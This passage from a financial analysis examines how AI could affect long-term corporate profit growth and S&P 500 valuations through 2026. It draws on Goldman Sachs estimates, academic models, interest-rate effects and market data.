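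*Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (2019), an earlier paper by Bordalo and his co-authors, also found that companies with the most optimistic long-term forecasts earned lower returns than those with the most pessimistic. In their 2024 paper, the gap averaged 5.5% a year. It was wider when optimism was widespread, rising to an estimated 23.5% a year when the average forecast for the whole market rose from 12.2% to 15.5%.

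Companies' growth rates do differ, but by less than some theories assume. *Do Cash Flows of Growth Stocks Really Grow Faster?* compares growth stocks, the most expensive fifth of companies relative to fundamentals, with the cheapest fifth. Since 1963, the growth stocks' dividends have grown about two percentage points a year faster in the long run, far less than the 19 points in theories that use duration to explain why cheap shares earn more. Before 1963, the cheap companies' dividends grew faster, at least for the first ten years.

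Two percentage points of extra annual growth can justify a much higher share price if investors expect the difference to last for ever. At an 8% discount rate, a company growing at 5% is worth 33 times next year's payout, while one growing at 3% is worth 20 times.

Long-term growth may be somewhat more predictable than Chan and colleagues' results suggest, even if investors have often predicted it poorly. In *Valuation and Long-Term Growth Expectations*, Tengulov, Zechner and Zwiebel (2025) estimated long-term growth from a wide range of company, industry and market characteristics. They found that share prices did not seem to reflect all of this information, and that using it to choose shares would have produced substantial extra returns.

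## How much could AI change long-term profit growth?

AI could raise company profits without changing the long-term growth rate that investors assume. Goldman's economists estimated that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth for ten years. *Goldman says the stock market has already priced in the AI boom* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that this would eventually raise US output and company earnings by roughly 15%. Growth would then return to its old rate, but from a higher level.

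A temporary boost to growth is worth far less to shareholders than a lasting one. The table shows the effect of several boosts on the earlier example of a $100 share that will pay $3 next year, with a discount rate (r) of 8% and growth (g) of 5%.

| Change in growth | New price | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points faster for twenty years | $107 | 7% |
| 1.5 points faster for ten years | $112 | 12% |
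| 0.5 points faster for ever | $120 | 20% |
| 1.5 points faster for ever | $200 | 100% |

### Goldman's first estimate

In 2023, Goldman Sachs described an early attempt by Hammond's team to include AI in its dividend discount model. At the time, the model assumed that S&P 500 earnings per share would grow by 4.9% a year over the next twenty years. Adding the economists' ten-year productivity boost raised that growth rate to 5.4% and the index's fair value by 9%. Other productivity scenarios raised fair value by 5% to 14%. Wider profit margins could have increased these figures, and higher taxes could have reduced them.

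The gain is small compared with normal swings in the economy. Analysts typically cut their forecasts of near-term earnings growth by 15 percentage points around a recession. Hammond's team calculated that long-term growth would have to rise by 1.5 points to offset that cut, three times the effect it expected from AI.

A 0.3 percentage point rise in interest rates would also have cancelled the central gain. The constant-growth formula gives almost the same result, with an increase in r from 8% to 8.3% lowering the price of the $100 share by 9%.

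### Larger profits or different winners

AI can also move profits from one company to another. In a note of 23 July 2026, Goldman distinguished between news that changes how much US companies as a whole can earn from AI and news that changes only which companies earn it. *搞清楚市场担心什么AI风险*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes the note in detail.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and $84 billion of that comes from profits more than ten years away, the proportion Goldman gives for high-growth companies. If a competitor with better AI takes all its business after year ten, the company is worth $16 billion. If the competitor is also in the S&P 500 and earns the same profits, it gains $84 billion, so the index's value doesn't change, and neither does the share of it that comes from profits after year ten.

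If the profits went to a private or foreign competitor outside the index, the index would lose the full $84 billion. If competition instead forced prices down and the winner earned only half as much, customers would keep the other half and the index would lose $42 billion, minus whatever its other companies saved as customers. Even $84 billion is only 0.14% of an index worth $60 trillion. Goldman's estimate that a one-point cut in growth would lower the index by 15% therefore applies to a cut across all companies, not to AI ruining some companies for the benefit of others.

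Goldman illustrated the distinction with five episodes. The VIX in the table is an index, calculated from option prices, of how much investors expect the S&P 500 to move.

| Event | What changed, according to Goldman | S&P 500 | VIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a cheap model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, January 2025 | Total | −1.5% | +20.5% |
| Doubts about whether high AI spending could continue, February 2026 | Total | −1.7% | +20.9% |
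| Jump in interest rates after US jobs data, June 2026 | Total | −2.6% | +39.7% |
| Google's plan to sell shares to pay for AI investment, 2 June 2026 | Division | Little change | Little change |
| Meta's plan to sell spare computing power, 1 July 2026 | Division | Little change | Little change |

The last two events caused large moves in individual companies' share prices. On Google's news, chip makers rose 5.8% and hyperscalers, the largest cloud and computing companies, fell 2.4%. On Meta's news, chip makers fell 6.4% and hyperscalers rose 2.5%. A company that raises money for AI will buy more chips, while one with spare computing power may buy fewer.

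Goldman chose and labelled these events after they happened, so they illustrate the idea better than they test it. DeepSeek is hard to classify because cheaper AI hurts the companies that sell it but helps everyone who uses it. Goldman counted DeepSeek as reducing total profits because the estimate covers only US companies' earnings, and some of the benefit goes to consumers.

In July, option prices implied larger average moves in individual S&P 500 shares than they had 99% of the time over 15 years, while the implied correlation between those shares was at a 15-year low. Investors were expecting large moves in different directions, as they would if they disagreed mainly about which companies would win. Fortune (2026) had reported in April that the shares of the biggest AI spenders no longer moved closely together.

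Software companies show how redistribution can affect the losers. In March, analysts were still raising earnings forecasts for many of them even as their shares fell, according to the investment manager Goelzer (2026). The shares had dropped 17% by late April, which could happen even if investors thought disaster was unlikely. If 84% of a company's value comes from profits beyond year ten, a one-in-five chance of losing all of those profits lowers the share price by 17% without changing forecasts for the next few years.

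Goelzer thought the sell-off might have gone too far, because large organisations find it slow and risky to change software suppliers. That is a good reason to trust the next few years' profits, but it protects profits less after year ten, when customers will have had plenty of time to switch.

### What investors have already paid for

In November 2025, Goldman's Wilson and Chang compared the total profits AI could add with the amount investors had already paid for them. For the first, they estimated the present value of the capital revenue from AI, which is the part of the extra output that goes to company owners instead of workers. For the second, they used the rise in the value of AI-related companies since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Goldman Sachs published an update in July 2026.

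| Date | Baseline value of future AI revenue | Optimistic case | Market value added since November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $8 trillion | $19 trillion | more than $19 trillion |
| July 2026 | $9 trillion | about $28 trillion | about $27 trillion |

The low estimate in November was $5 trillion. In the seven months to July, the market value added grew by about 40%, while the baseline rose by an eighth. The optimistic case of $28 trillion, which Wallstreetcn reports, requires faster productivity growth, quicker adoption and a larger share for capital, all at once.

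The baseline fits the earlier estimate that AI could raise earnings by 15%, since 15% of the S&P 500's $60 trillion is $9 trillion. This is only a rough check, because Goldman's figure covers all US companies and the gains would arrive gradually.

The market value figure overstates what investors have paid for AI, because hyperscalers have large businesses that have little to do with it and some of the increase is an ordinary return that shareholders would have expected anyway. Goldman's note of 23 July put the increase at about $26 trillion, or $23 trillion after subtracting an ordinary return. If investors decided that the $9 trillion baseline was right, AI-related companies would lose $14 trillion in value. That is about one and a half times the loss Goldman expects from a one-point cut in growth across the whole index, though part of the $14 trillion would fall on private companies.

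But AI-related companies can be worth more than AI adds to total profits if they take profits from others. Wilson and Chang consider this the most credible case for further gains, though it requires AI companies to keep a larger portion of profits than the average company does. Some of the extra value would not raise the value of the index as a whole, because other companies' shares should fall by the amount they stand to lose. Software shares did fall in early 2026.

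Wilson and Chang warned in November of two mistakes that have led investors to overpay in past booms. They call the first the fallacy of aggregation. Investors may value each chip designer, AI developer and cloud company as if it will be one of the winners. If a market will be worth $100 billion and investors price three companies as if each will win half of it, they pay $150 billion in total, even though each price can look reasonable alone.

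The other is the fallacy of extrapolation, in which investors treat early profits as permanent although competition usually erodes them. In the example of the $100 share, payouts in the first three years make up 8% of the value. If half of the company's profits disappear after year three, the share should lose 46% of its value, even if every forecast for the first three years was correct. This mistake is behind the "earnings bubble" that Wilson and Chang feared among AI suppliers in July.

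Those suppliers' customers had earned little from their spending by then. In Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), a podcast from June, the bank's analyst Jim Covello pointed out that business users, AI developers and hyperscalers had yet to earn a return, and argued that chip makers could not remain the only ones to benefit. In October, Lichtenberg's *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak* (2026) reported that Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo had found "zero financial payoff" outside Big Tech. The payoff may never come, or it may just be slow. Hammond's team noted in 2023 that US share prices seemed to reflect the benefits of electricity only after productivity had risen.

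### If AI spending falls back

In Hammond's extreme case from September 2025, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle cut their investment to 2022 levels. The lost sales would equal 30% of the $1 trillion in sales growth that Goldman expected across the S&P 500 in 2026, as Edwards reported. Lower long-term growth estimates would reduce the index's valuation multiple by 15% to 20%.

Share prices equal profits times a multiple, so they would fall further if profits fell too. If profits fell 10%, the index would lose between 24% and 28%.

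*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the five companies' investment at $155 billion in 2022 and a forecast $755 billion in 2026. The same return to the 2022 level would now remove $600 billion a year, about twice the $300 billion of lost sales in Hammond's scenario.

The effect on the index would depend on why hyperscalers cut spending. If they lost faith in the returns from AI, or could no longer borrow cheaply, expected profits would fall overall. If they found ways to do the same work with fewer chips, chip makers would lose revenue and the hyperscalers would keep the cash. Goldman uses this example in its July note to show that the same announcement can have either effect.

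### Estimates from outside Goldman

Economists outside Goldman disagree widely about how much AI will add to growth, but most surveyed forecasts are modest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela, Abaluck and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about the US economy. The median forecast in every group was output growth of 2.5% a year after inflation. Government and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

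Profits could grow faster than output if workers receive a smaller share of it. The economists in the survey expected labour's share of output to fall from about 55.5% in 2025 to 50% by 2050, according to TEBI's *AI and stock returns*, an article on an investment education website. Capital's share would rise from 44.5% to 50%, adding nearly half a percentage point a year to capital income growth. Combined with faster output growth, this would make capital income grow roughly 1 to 1.3 percentage points a year faster than it would under official forecasts and an unchanged labour share. Not all of the difference is due to AI, and capital income includes rents and the profits of unlisted companies.

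The survey also asked about rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many kinds of mental and physical work by 2030. Economists gave this a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. In that case, they expected the economy to grow 3.5% a year, making it 25% larger in 2050 than in their main forecast, and labour's share of income to fall to 45%. Together, these changes would make capital income about 38% larger in 2050, equivalent to about 1.3 percentage points of extra growth a year for 24 years. In the example, that would raise the share price from $100 to about $123.

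Scenarios built from models extend much further. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, calculated that AI would add less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030 if change is modest. In their extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output grows by 15% a year. They use these scenarios to illustrate a framework and do not predict which will happen. The constant-growth formula stops working if such growth lasts, because the growth rate, g, would exceed the discount rate, r.

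Wachter and Wachter worked backwards from what companies are spending to the productivity gain that would justify it. They assumed that the five big investors keep adding capital until the last dollar breaks even. The amount of capital worth owning is then proportional to productivity, and the planned investment up to 2027 makes sense only if the AI sector's productivity has risen by a factor of about 2.7. That increase alone would add about 5% to US output by 2030.

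They then assumed a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. One more jump would bring the addition to 20%, and two would bring it to 58%. The probability-weighted average is about 26%, far more than the survey's economists expected. By comparison, Wachter and Wachter cite economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points over a decade.

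Wachter and Wachter's result depends on managers being right about the returns. They acknowledge that managers may be caught up in a bubble, or in a race in which companies invest as if they will win market shares that add up to more than the whole market. The race would be another case of Wilson and Chang's fallacy of aggregation, with managers making the mistake instead of shareholders.

Wachter and Wachter used share prices to estimate growth after 2030. They subtracted the S&P 500's dividend yield of 1.06% from a discount rate of about 8% after inflation, which implies dividend growth of around 7% a year. To match that growth in their model, they had to assume a 4% chance each year of another productivity jump. Because this estimate leaves out buybacks, it is too high as a forecast of growth in companies' total payouts. Using the payout yield of about 2.8% calculated earlier lowers the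 implied growth to about 5.2% and the yearly chance of a jump to about 3%.

The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a US think tank, is sceptical of the same share prices. Its *The AI Bubble Monitor* (2026) argues that they require either unprecedented productivity growth or an unprecedented further shift of income from wages to profits.

There is some evidence that AI is shifting income from workers to the owners of companies. Swedroe, in *AI Is Growing the Pie*, summarises a study by Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis of US industries from 2017 to 2024. Output rose faster where workers' occupations were more exposed to AI, but workers received only about 29% of the gain, compared with roughly 60% of output normally. If capital keeps 71% of what AI adds instead of 40%, owners gain almost 1.8 times as much from each dollar of extra output. But the estimated effect begins suddenly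 in 2021, before most companies used generative AI, so part of it may reflect differences in how industries recovered from the pandemic.

Even large gains for capital may not reach people who own shares today. TEBI cites research by Jason Hsu and colleagues, who found no reliable link between economic growth and stock returns in 21 developed countries from 1900 to 2019. The correlation was −0.31, which could be due to chance. Hammond's team similarly found that productivity growth explained 1% of the variation in the S&P 500's five-year returns. Hsu and colleagues argue that competition passes most of the benefits of new technology to workers and consumers.

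New companies also take some of the profits. William Bernstein and Robert Arnott found that in countries not devastated by war, dividends per share grew by 0.7% a year in the twentieth century while economies grew by 3.0%. This gap may be smaller for S&P 500 companies, which currently buy back more shares than they issue, but they will still lose some profits to companies founded later.

The survey evidence suggests that 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points is a reasonable range for how much AI could add to the index's profit growth over two decades. A permanent increase of that size would require much stronger assumptions. A single company's profits could change far more, falling to zero after year ten or multiplying if the company takes over a market.

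### Will AI raise interest rates?

Hammond found that a rise of 0.3 percentage points in interest rates could cancel the AI gain, which makes rates almost as important as growth. His team thought AI could lower rates by holding down prices, but could also raise them, because companies would borrow to invest in AI and governments might borrow to support people who lost their jobs.

Robeco's *Divergent* reports that nearly 60% of economists in a February 2026 poll by the University of Chicago's Clark Center thought AI would have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate. This is the inflation-adjusted rate that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down. A change that economists consider negligible could still matter to shareholders, because small changes can move the price of cash expected far in the future.

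The effect of a rise in real interest rates on share prices also depends on how long it lasts. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) models a boom in which optimism raises share prices and the demand for investment, which pushes real rates up. If the boom lasts long enough for companies to build up a large stock of capital, real rates end up lower. In the example, a 0.3-point rise lasting ten years would lower the price by about 2.4%, compared with 9% if it were permanent.

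The return investors require for taking risk could change by more. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the AI transition raises the risk-free interest rate by about half a percentage point and the equity premium by about three points, because nobody knows how many productivity jumps will come. Together these would raise the discount rate on shares by about 3.5 points, and growth would have to rise by as much to keep the price unchanged. The size of the increase depends heavily on the preferences they assume, and they caution that economists do not fully understand how such risks affect interest rates and share returns.

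### AI shares as insurance

Investors might instead accept a lower return on AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) suggests that people may buy these shares as protection against AI. If AI takes over much of people's work, wages will fall just as AI companies' profits soar. Shares that pay most when their owners are poorest are valuable as insurance, so their price can be high even if nobody expects AI to take over that work soon.

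Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, uses "singularity" to mean a sudden leap in AI that displaces ordinary investors' income. In the main version of the model, such a leap raises the economy's total consumption by 50% but halves ordinary households' share, leaving them 25% worse off. Dividends from AI companies rise to 3.2 times their previous level, and dividends from other companies rise by 20%. Households dislike risk enough that an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to them after the leap as it would be without one.

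| Yearly chance of a singularity | Price-dividend ratio of AI shares | Price-dividend ratio of other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |

If the leap has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares in the model cost twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. Most of the difference comes from their value as insurance against the leap. If an extra dollar were worth the same to households with or without the leap, the same dividend forecasts would give price-dividend ratios of 11.8 for AI shares and 9.7 for the others. An analyst who applied one discount rate to both groups would mistake this insurance value for faster expected growth.

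The effect exists because households cannot buy the private companies and founders' stakes that would gain most. If they could, they would insure themselves directly and the premium on listed AI shares would mostly disappear. The premium also shrinks if a singularity might kill everyone, because insurance would then be useless. If one in five singularities is fatal, the ratio for AI shares falls from 26.5 to 20.5, assuming a 1% yearly chance of a singularity.

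The mechanism can have a strong effect on prices in the model, but these numbers are not estimates of how much it adds to real prices. All the model's price-dividend ratios are far below the S&P 500's actual ratio of about 94, and nobody has measured the probability of a singularity. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline. Chen notes in the preface that one proposition, about whether households would block AI development, is wrong as stated, but the price calculations do not depend on it.

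Chen's model and Wachter and Wachter's predict opposite effects on returns because they differ on who benefits from AI. In Wachter and Wachter's model, investors share in the boom, so AI shares pay off when investors are already rich, and they demand a higher return for holding them. In Chen's, investors lose their income and accept a lower return on AI shares. In *AI Premium*, Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu (2026) found a return premium on shares exposed to AI, including those of companies outside technology, but not in emerging markets. This favours the prediction of a higher required return, although a few years of unexpectedly good news about AI could have produced the same premium even if investors had been willing to accept a lower return.

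## Did prices after April 2026 behave as the estimate implies?

In early December 2026, the S&P 500 was only about 1% higher than when Goldman published its estimate, although analysts' forecast of profits over the next twelve months had risen by about 21%. Investors were therefore paying about a sixth less for each dollar of expected profit. They may have lost confidence in the distant future, responded to higher interest rates, or thought the extra profit was temporary.

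The one forecast in Goldman's note that later events could contradict was that uncertainty about terminal values would last at least several quarters. Ben Snider, the bank's chief US equity strategist, had already gone further on growth stocks, warning that the uncertainty would last "for quarters if not years", according to Yahoo Finance's *Goldman Sachs With A Reality Check On AI*, published on 13 April 2026. He thought it would probably end only with evidence that AI was not displacing these companies' existing businesses. By then, the P/E of the median company on Goldman's list of long-term growth stocks had fallen 30%, according to Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs just found a reason to like Nvidia stock again*.

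Investors were still reluctant to pay for lasting growth in July. ANI's *Goldman Sachs flags 3 investment themes beyond AI* describes 15 companies that Goldman calls "compounders", which have healthy balance sheets and high returns on capital. Over three years, the median compounder's earnings per share had grown more than twice as fast as the median S&P 500 company's. But the group's shares had lagged the average company in the index by 7 percentage points that year, and their valuation premium was unusually small. In September, Snider still expected investors to remain unsure about AI's long-term effect on profits. Goldman's forecast has held so far, but only over seven months.

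### Profits rose faster than prices

In late May, Goldman Sachs' *The S&P 500 Is Forecast to Climb* (2026) attributed the year's rally entirely to profit growth. Goldman forecast earnings per share of $340 for 2026 and $385 for 2027, with companies that benefit from AI spending supplying about half of the growth. Financial Express reported that by September Goldman had raised the 2027 figure to $415. The growth rates Goldman gave in April imply about $338 for 2027, so the forecast had risen by 23% in five months.

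The table shows how little of this was reflected in share prices. The last column is the profit investors were expecting, calculated by dividing the index by its forward P/E. The P/Es come from different data providers, whose figures can differ by a few tenths.

| Date in 2026 | S&P 500 | Forward P/E | Expected profit per unit of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April | about 7,170 | 21 | $341 |
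| 29 May | 7,580 | about 21 | $361 |
| 21 September | 7,764 | 19 | $409 |
| 30 October | 7,580 | 18.5 | $410 |
| Early December | about 7,250 | 17.5 | $414 |

Capital's *Bursa americană stagnează de cinci luni* reports that the S&P 500 closed on 30 October within a hundredth of a point of its level five months earlier. A version of the index that weights every company equally gained 4.7% over the same period. The S&P 500 had reached a record of about 7,800 on 6 October, but technology shares then began to fall.

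The slide steepened after the US midterm elections on 3 November, in which Democrats won control of Congress. Investors feared the result would slow data-centre construction, and technology shares had their biggest one-day fall in more than six years, according to NDTV Profit's *Is Wall Street Underpricing AI Now?*. On 5 November, the index's forward P/E dropped to 17.7, the lowest since November 2023, according to finanzen.at's *The S&P 500 Looks Cheaper Than It Has in Over 3 Years* (2026).

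Prices recovered for a few days and then fell again. According to *Stock market correction?* (Ma, 2026), the week ending 20 November was the worst since the early days of the COVID-19 pandemic. The index ended that week near 6,900, almost 12% below its record. Dividing 6,900 by expected profit of $410 gives a forward P/E of about 16.8.

By early December, the index had regained some of the loss and was about 7% below its October record. Stocks of companies that supply the chips, equipment, power and data centres for AI had lost about 22%, while the rest of the index had gained about 7%. These figures are consistent only if the AI infrastructure group makes up nearly half of the index's value. The technology sector made up a little over 35% in November, so the group probably includes cloud companies such as Alphabet and Amazon, which belong to other sectors.

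In Goldman's sensitivities, slower long-term growth lowers the prices of both high-growth and low-growth stocks. After October, however, half of the index fell and the other half rose, so investors were not simply becoming more pessimistic about US companies in general. The companies that suffered had also changed since April, when investors feared that AI would take business from software companies. In November they feared for the companies supplying AI.

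### Two sets of profit forecasts

Press reports give different figures for how fast Goldman expects profits to grow. Reuters' *Goldman Sachs sees S&P 500 rising to 8,700 next year* gives 36% for 2026 and 11% for 2027. finanzen.at's *Goldman Sachs Research Expects Slower S&P 500 Earnings Growth in 2027* (2026), citing Bloomberg, gives 29% and 18%.

The figures of 36% and 11% match the strategists' forecasts of earnings per share. In May, Goldman forecast $340 for 2026, up 24% from the previous year, which puts 2025 at about $274. In September, it forecast $415 for 2027, up 11% from the previous year, which puts 2026 at about $374. The increase from $274 in 2025 to $374 in 2026 is 36%.

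Neither the article nor its summary of Bloomberg's report explains what the 29% and 18% figures measure, but they lead to almost the same profit in 2027. Starting from $274, they give $353 for 2026 and $417 for 2027. Nearly all of the difference is in 2026, when the gap of about $20 per unit comes to roughly $170 billion across the index.

One-off gains could explain a gap of that size. Large technology companies recorded about $150 billion of paper profit in the second quarter because their stakes in private companies rose in value. Goldman expected more of these gains in the second half of 2026 and far fewer in 2027. A forecast that leaves them out would show slower growth in 2026 and faster growth in 2027. This explanation is an inference, and the lower figures may instead reflect other analysts' forecasts, which averaged growth of more than 16% for 2027.

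In both versions, 2027 profit is about $415. The index's forward P/E of 17.5 in early December implies expected profit of $414 over the next twelve months, which is almost the same period as calendar year 2027. The P/E is therefore consistent with Goldman's forecasts, whichever version's growth rates are right.

### Why investors worry about 2028

Snider has said that clients are worried about earnings in 2028 and beyond. According to Ma, the wealth manager UBS wrote in November that it expected profits to rise again in 2027, but that investors were asking whether AI spending could support profits into 2028.

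Goldman expects the largest cloud companies to spend $800 billion on capital investment in 2026, $1.2 trillion in 2027 and $1.4 trillion in 2028. Annual growth in spending would slow from 94% in 2026 to 50% in 2027 and 17% in 2028. Roberts (2026) argues in *AI CapEx And Earnings* that this slowdown is enough to hurt profits even if spending never falls.

The reason is the delay Wilson and Chang described between suppliers' revenue and buyers' costs. If cloud companies spend $800 billion on equipment that lasts five years, they record a cost of $160 billion in each of those years. If they spend another $800 billion the next year, suppliers' revenue stays level, but the buyers' yearly cost rises by another $160 billion, minus any depreciation that ends on older equipment. Total profit can then fall even while spending is at a record high.

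Goldman estimates that raising or lowering 2027 spending by $250 billion would raise or lower that year's earnings growth by about 6 percentage points. From this, Roberts calculates that earnings would grow by only about 1.4% if spending stayed at $800 billion. In Goldman's main forecast, AI investment supplies almost half of profit growth in 2026 and becomes a slight drag in 2028. Goldman still expects total earnings to rise to $460 per unit in 2028, with economic growth and productivity gains replacing the lost support.

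The year 2028 is well inside Goldman's ten-year forecast period, so a worry about 2028 is not strictly a worry about terminal value. But lost profit from 2028 to 2030 is too small to explain the fall in prices by itself. In the earlier example of the $100 share, all payouts in those three years are worth $7.88 together. Investors would have to expect companies in the index to pay shareholders almost nothing for three years for that loss alone to lower the index by 7%.

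The price falls much further if profits drop in 2028 and then grow from that lower level. If payouts are 10% lower than expected in every year from 2028 onwards but still grow by 5% a year, the share loses $9.72, of which $7.55 comes from payouts after year ten. Investors can therefore cut terminal value by a tenth without changing the long-term growth rate they assume.

A 22% fall in AI infrastructure stocks is hard to explain without a loss of terminal value, because the first ten years make up only 16% of their value if they resemble Goldman's high-growth companies. Using the gap reconstructed earlier for that group, cutting growth after year ten by about 0.7 percentage points would produce the whole fall. So would a permanent drop in profits of a little over a fifth, starting in 2028. Share prices alone are not enough to tell which of the two investors expected.

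### An earnings bubble?

Peter Oppenheimer, Goldman's chief global equity strategist, argued in August that the danger lay in profits, not valuations. According to Investing.com's *Goldman: The real AI risk is an earnings bubble, not valuations* (2026), his team found that the five largest US companies had a forward P/E only slightly above that of the other 495. Software companies worldwide traded at about a 20% premium, compared with nearly 200% in 2000. But technology companies' ten-year earnings growth had accelerated well beyond its 2000 peak.

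A low P/E is reassuring only if the profit lasts. The memory-chip maker Micron is the clearest example in *The record stock market rests on some big one-offs*, a spring column in the Hindustan Times. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the median forecast of its 2027 earnings rose from $19 a share to $101, while its share price slightly more than doubled, so its P/E fell by more than half. Investors apparently expected profits to soar and then shrink again once chip makers had built more factories. By September, memory producers were earning gross margins of about 80%, more than twice their historical average.

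Nvidia's price reflects similar doubt among investors. After the company's long-time chief executive left, Reuters reported that its forward P/E in mid-November was about 11.7, the lowest since 2012. At a discount rate of 8%, a company whose profit never grew and went entirely to shareholders would be worth 12.5 times that profit. Investors who required 8% must therefore have expected Nvidia's profit to fall eventually. If they required 10%, the same company would be worth 10 times its profit, and Nvidia's price would allow for a little growth.

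These companies are large enough to affect the whole index. HSBC estimates that Nvidia and Micron will supply about half of the growth in the index's earnings per share in 2027, according to Andy Chen in *S&P 500 Pulls Back Over 10% From High in Brief Technical Correction*.

Measures that average profit over many years are less distorted by a temporary surge. The Shiller P/E, which divides prices by average inflation-adjusted profit over the past ten years, had risen above 40 by early October, a level it had previously reached only in the dot-com boom. But it makes shares look too expensive when profits have risen for good. With the forward P/E near a three-year low and the Shiller P/E near a record, whether shares are cheap depends largely on how long the AI profits last.

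Estimates of implied growth disagree for a similar reason. HSBC found that the medium-term profit growth implied by the index had dropped from 16% a year in mid-2025 to about 7% in November, close to its ten-year average. Oppenheimer's team found in August that implied growth for technology was still rising but remained below its dot-com peak. The two banks measured different groups of companies at different times, and probably used different models. In the one-stage dividend discount model Oppenheimer's team used, higher bond yields can raise implied growth even if nobody has become more optimistic. If higher yields raise the discount rate from 8% to 8.6% and the payout yield stays at 3%, implied growth rises from 5% to 5.6%.

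### How much did interest rates matter?

In April 2026, Goldman forecast that the yield on ten-year US government bonds would fall by nearly 0.2 percentage points, to 4.1%, by the end of the year, which implies that it was then about 4.3%. By 24 November, the yield had risen to 4.91%. Investors expected the US Federal Reserve to raise its interest rate by about another 0.65 percentage points by mid-2027, because inflation had been above target for more than five years.

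A rise of 0.6 points is large enough to explain the entire fall in the index's P/E. In the earlier calculations, a discount rate of 8% and growth of 5% gave a P/E of 21, and raising the discount rate to 8.6% lowers it to 17.5. Peter Callahan, a technology specialist at Goldman, also named higher yields as one reason valuations on the Nasdaq, the technology-heavy US exchange, had fallen by about 20% in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Trade Broadens Beyond Semiconductors As Investors Seek New Winners*.

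The match is too close to take literally. It depends on the assumptions that yields will stay higher permanently and that investors still want the same extra return for holding shares. Inflation also accounts for part of the rise in yields, and it raises companies' future profits in dollars as well as the discount rate.

Higher rates should also lower valuations across the market, but most of the fall was in technology. The technology sector's forward P/E fell from above 32 in October 2025 to 17.1 in early November 2026, while the index's fell from about 23 to 17.9. Technology was 35% of the index on both dates, so the P/E of all other companies must have fallen from about 20 to 18.4. That is an 8% drop, compared with 47% for technology.

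In the reconstruction of Goldman's model, a higher discount rate lowers the value of high-growth stocks by about twice as much as that of low-growth ones. If rates caused the whole 8% fall outside technology, they would explain a fall of less than 20% in technology. Doubts about AI profits are a better explanation for most of the rest of technology's fall. This division is rough because the companies outside technology include Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and the comparison starts six months before Goldman's note.

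Goldman expects the Federal Reserve to move towards cuts in late 2027, while Morgan Stanley thinks cuts may not begin until 2028, according to finanzen.net's *Aktienmarkt 2027* (2026). Goldman's November strategy report recommends growth stocks with long durations, whose profits lie far in the future, as likely winners if bond yields fall, according to 黃's *大行觀點｜高盛：標普500指數明年可望再漲16%*.

### The terminal share in December 2026

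No updated Goldman estimate of the terminal share is public, so any figure for December has to be calculated from the payout yield. If companies still pay out 63% of expected profit, a fall in the P/E from 21 to 17.5 raises the yield from 3% to 3.6%. With a discount rate of 8%, the constant-growth formula then gives a terminal share of about 71%, down from 75% in April. At the November low, when the P/E was 16.8, the share would have been about 70%.

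This calculation treats the higher profit as permanent. Suppose instead that profit and payouts are 21% above their earlier path for only three years and then return to it. The extra payouts add $1.70 to the value of the $100 share, and the P/E drops from 21 to 17.7 because profit rises much more than the price. That is close to what happened to the index, although seven months of ordinary growth should have raised its price by about another 3%. Terminal value is still $75.45, now out of $101.70, so it falls only from 75% to 74% of the total.

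The payout assumption matters just as much. At a P/E of 17.5, an index worth about $61 trillion has expected profit of about $3.5 trillion, and 63% of that is $2.2 trillion. By the earlier estimate, companies would pay out only about $1.8 trillion in 2026.

| Assumption | Terminal share, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Payouts are 63% of expected profit, and the higher profit lasts | 71% |
| Payouts are 63% of expected profit, but profit returns to its earlier path after three years | 74% |
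| Payouts continue at the 2026 pace of about $1.8 trillion | 75% |

New share sales by companies in the index could raise the figure further. Goldman expected these sales to reach a record in 2026, though to total less than companies would spend on buybacks, according to Newsquawk's *Goldman Sachs sees earnings growth driving S&P 500 higher*.

The estimate of 71% is therefore the low end of a plausible range, and the terminal share may hardly have changed since April. Cash flow in 2027 will help narrow the range. HSBC expects the large cloud companies' free cash flow, the cash left after investment, to start recovering in the first half of that year if their cloud businesses grow faster and forecasts of their spending rise more slowly. If companies in the index then raised their payouts to a sustainable $2.2 trillion a year and share prices did not change, the terminal share would be about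 71%.
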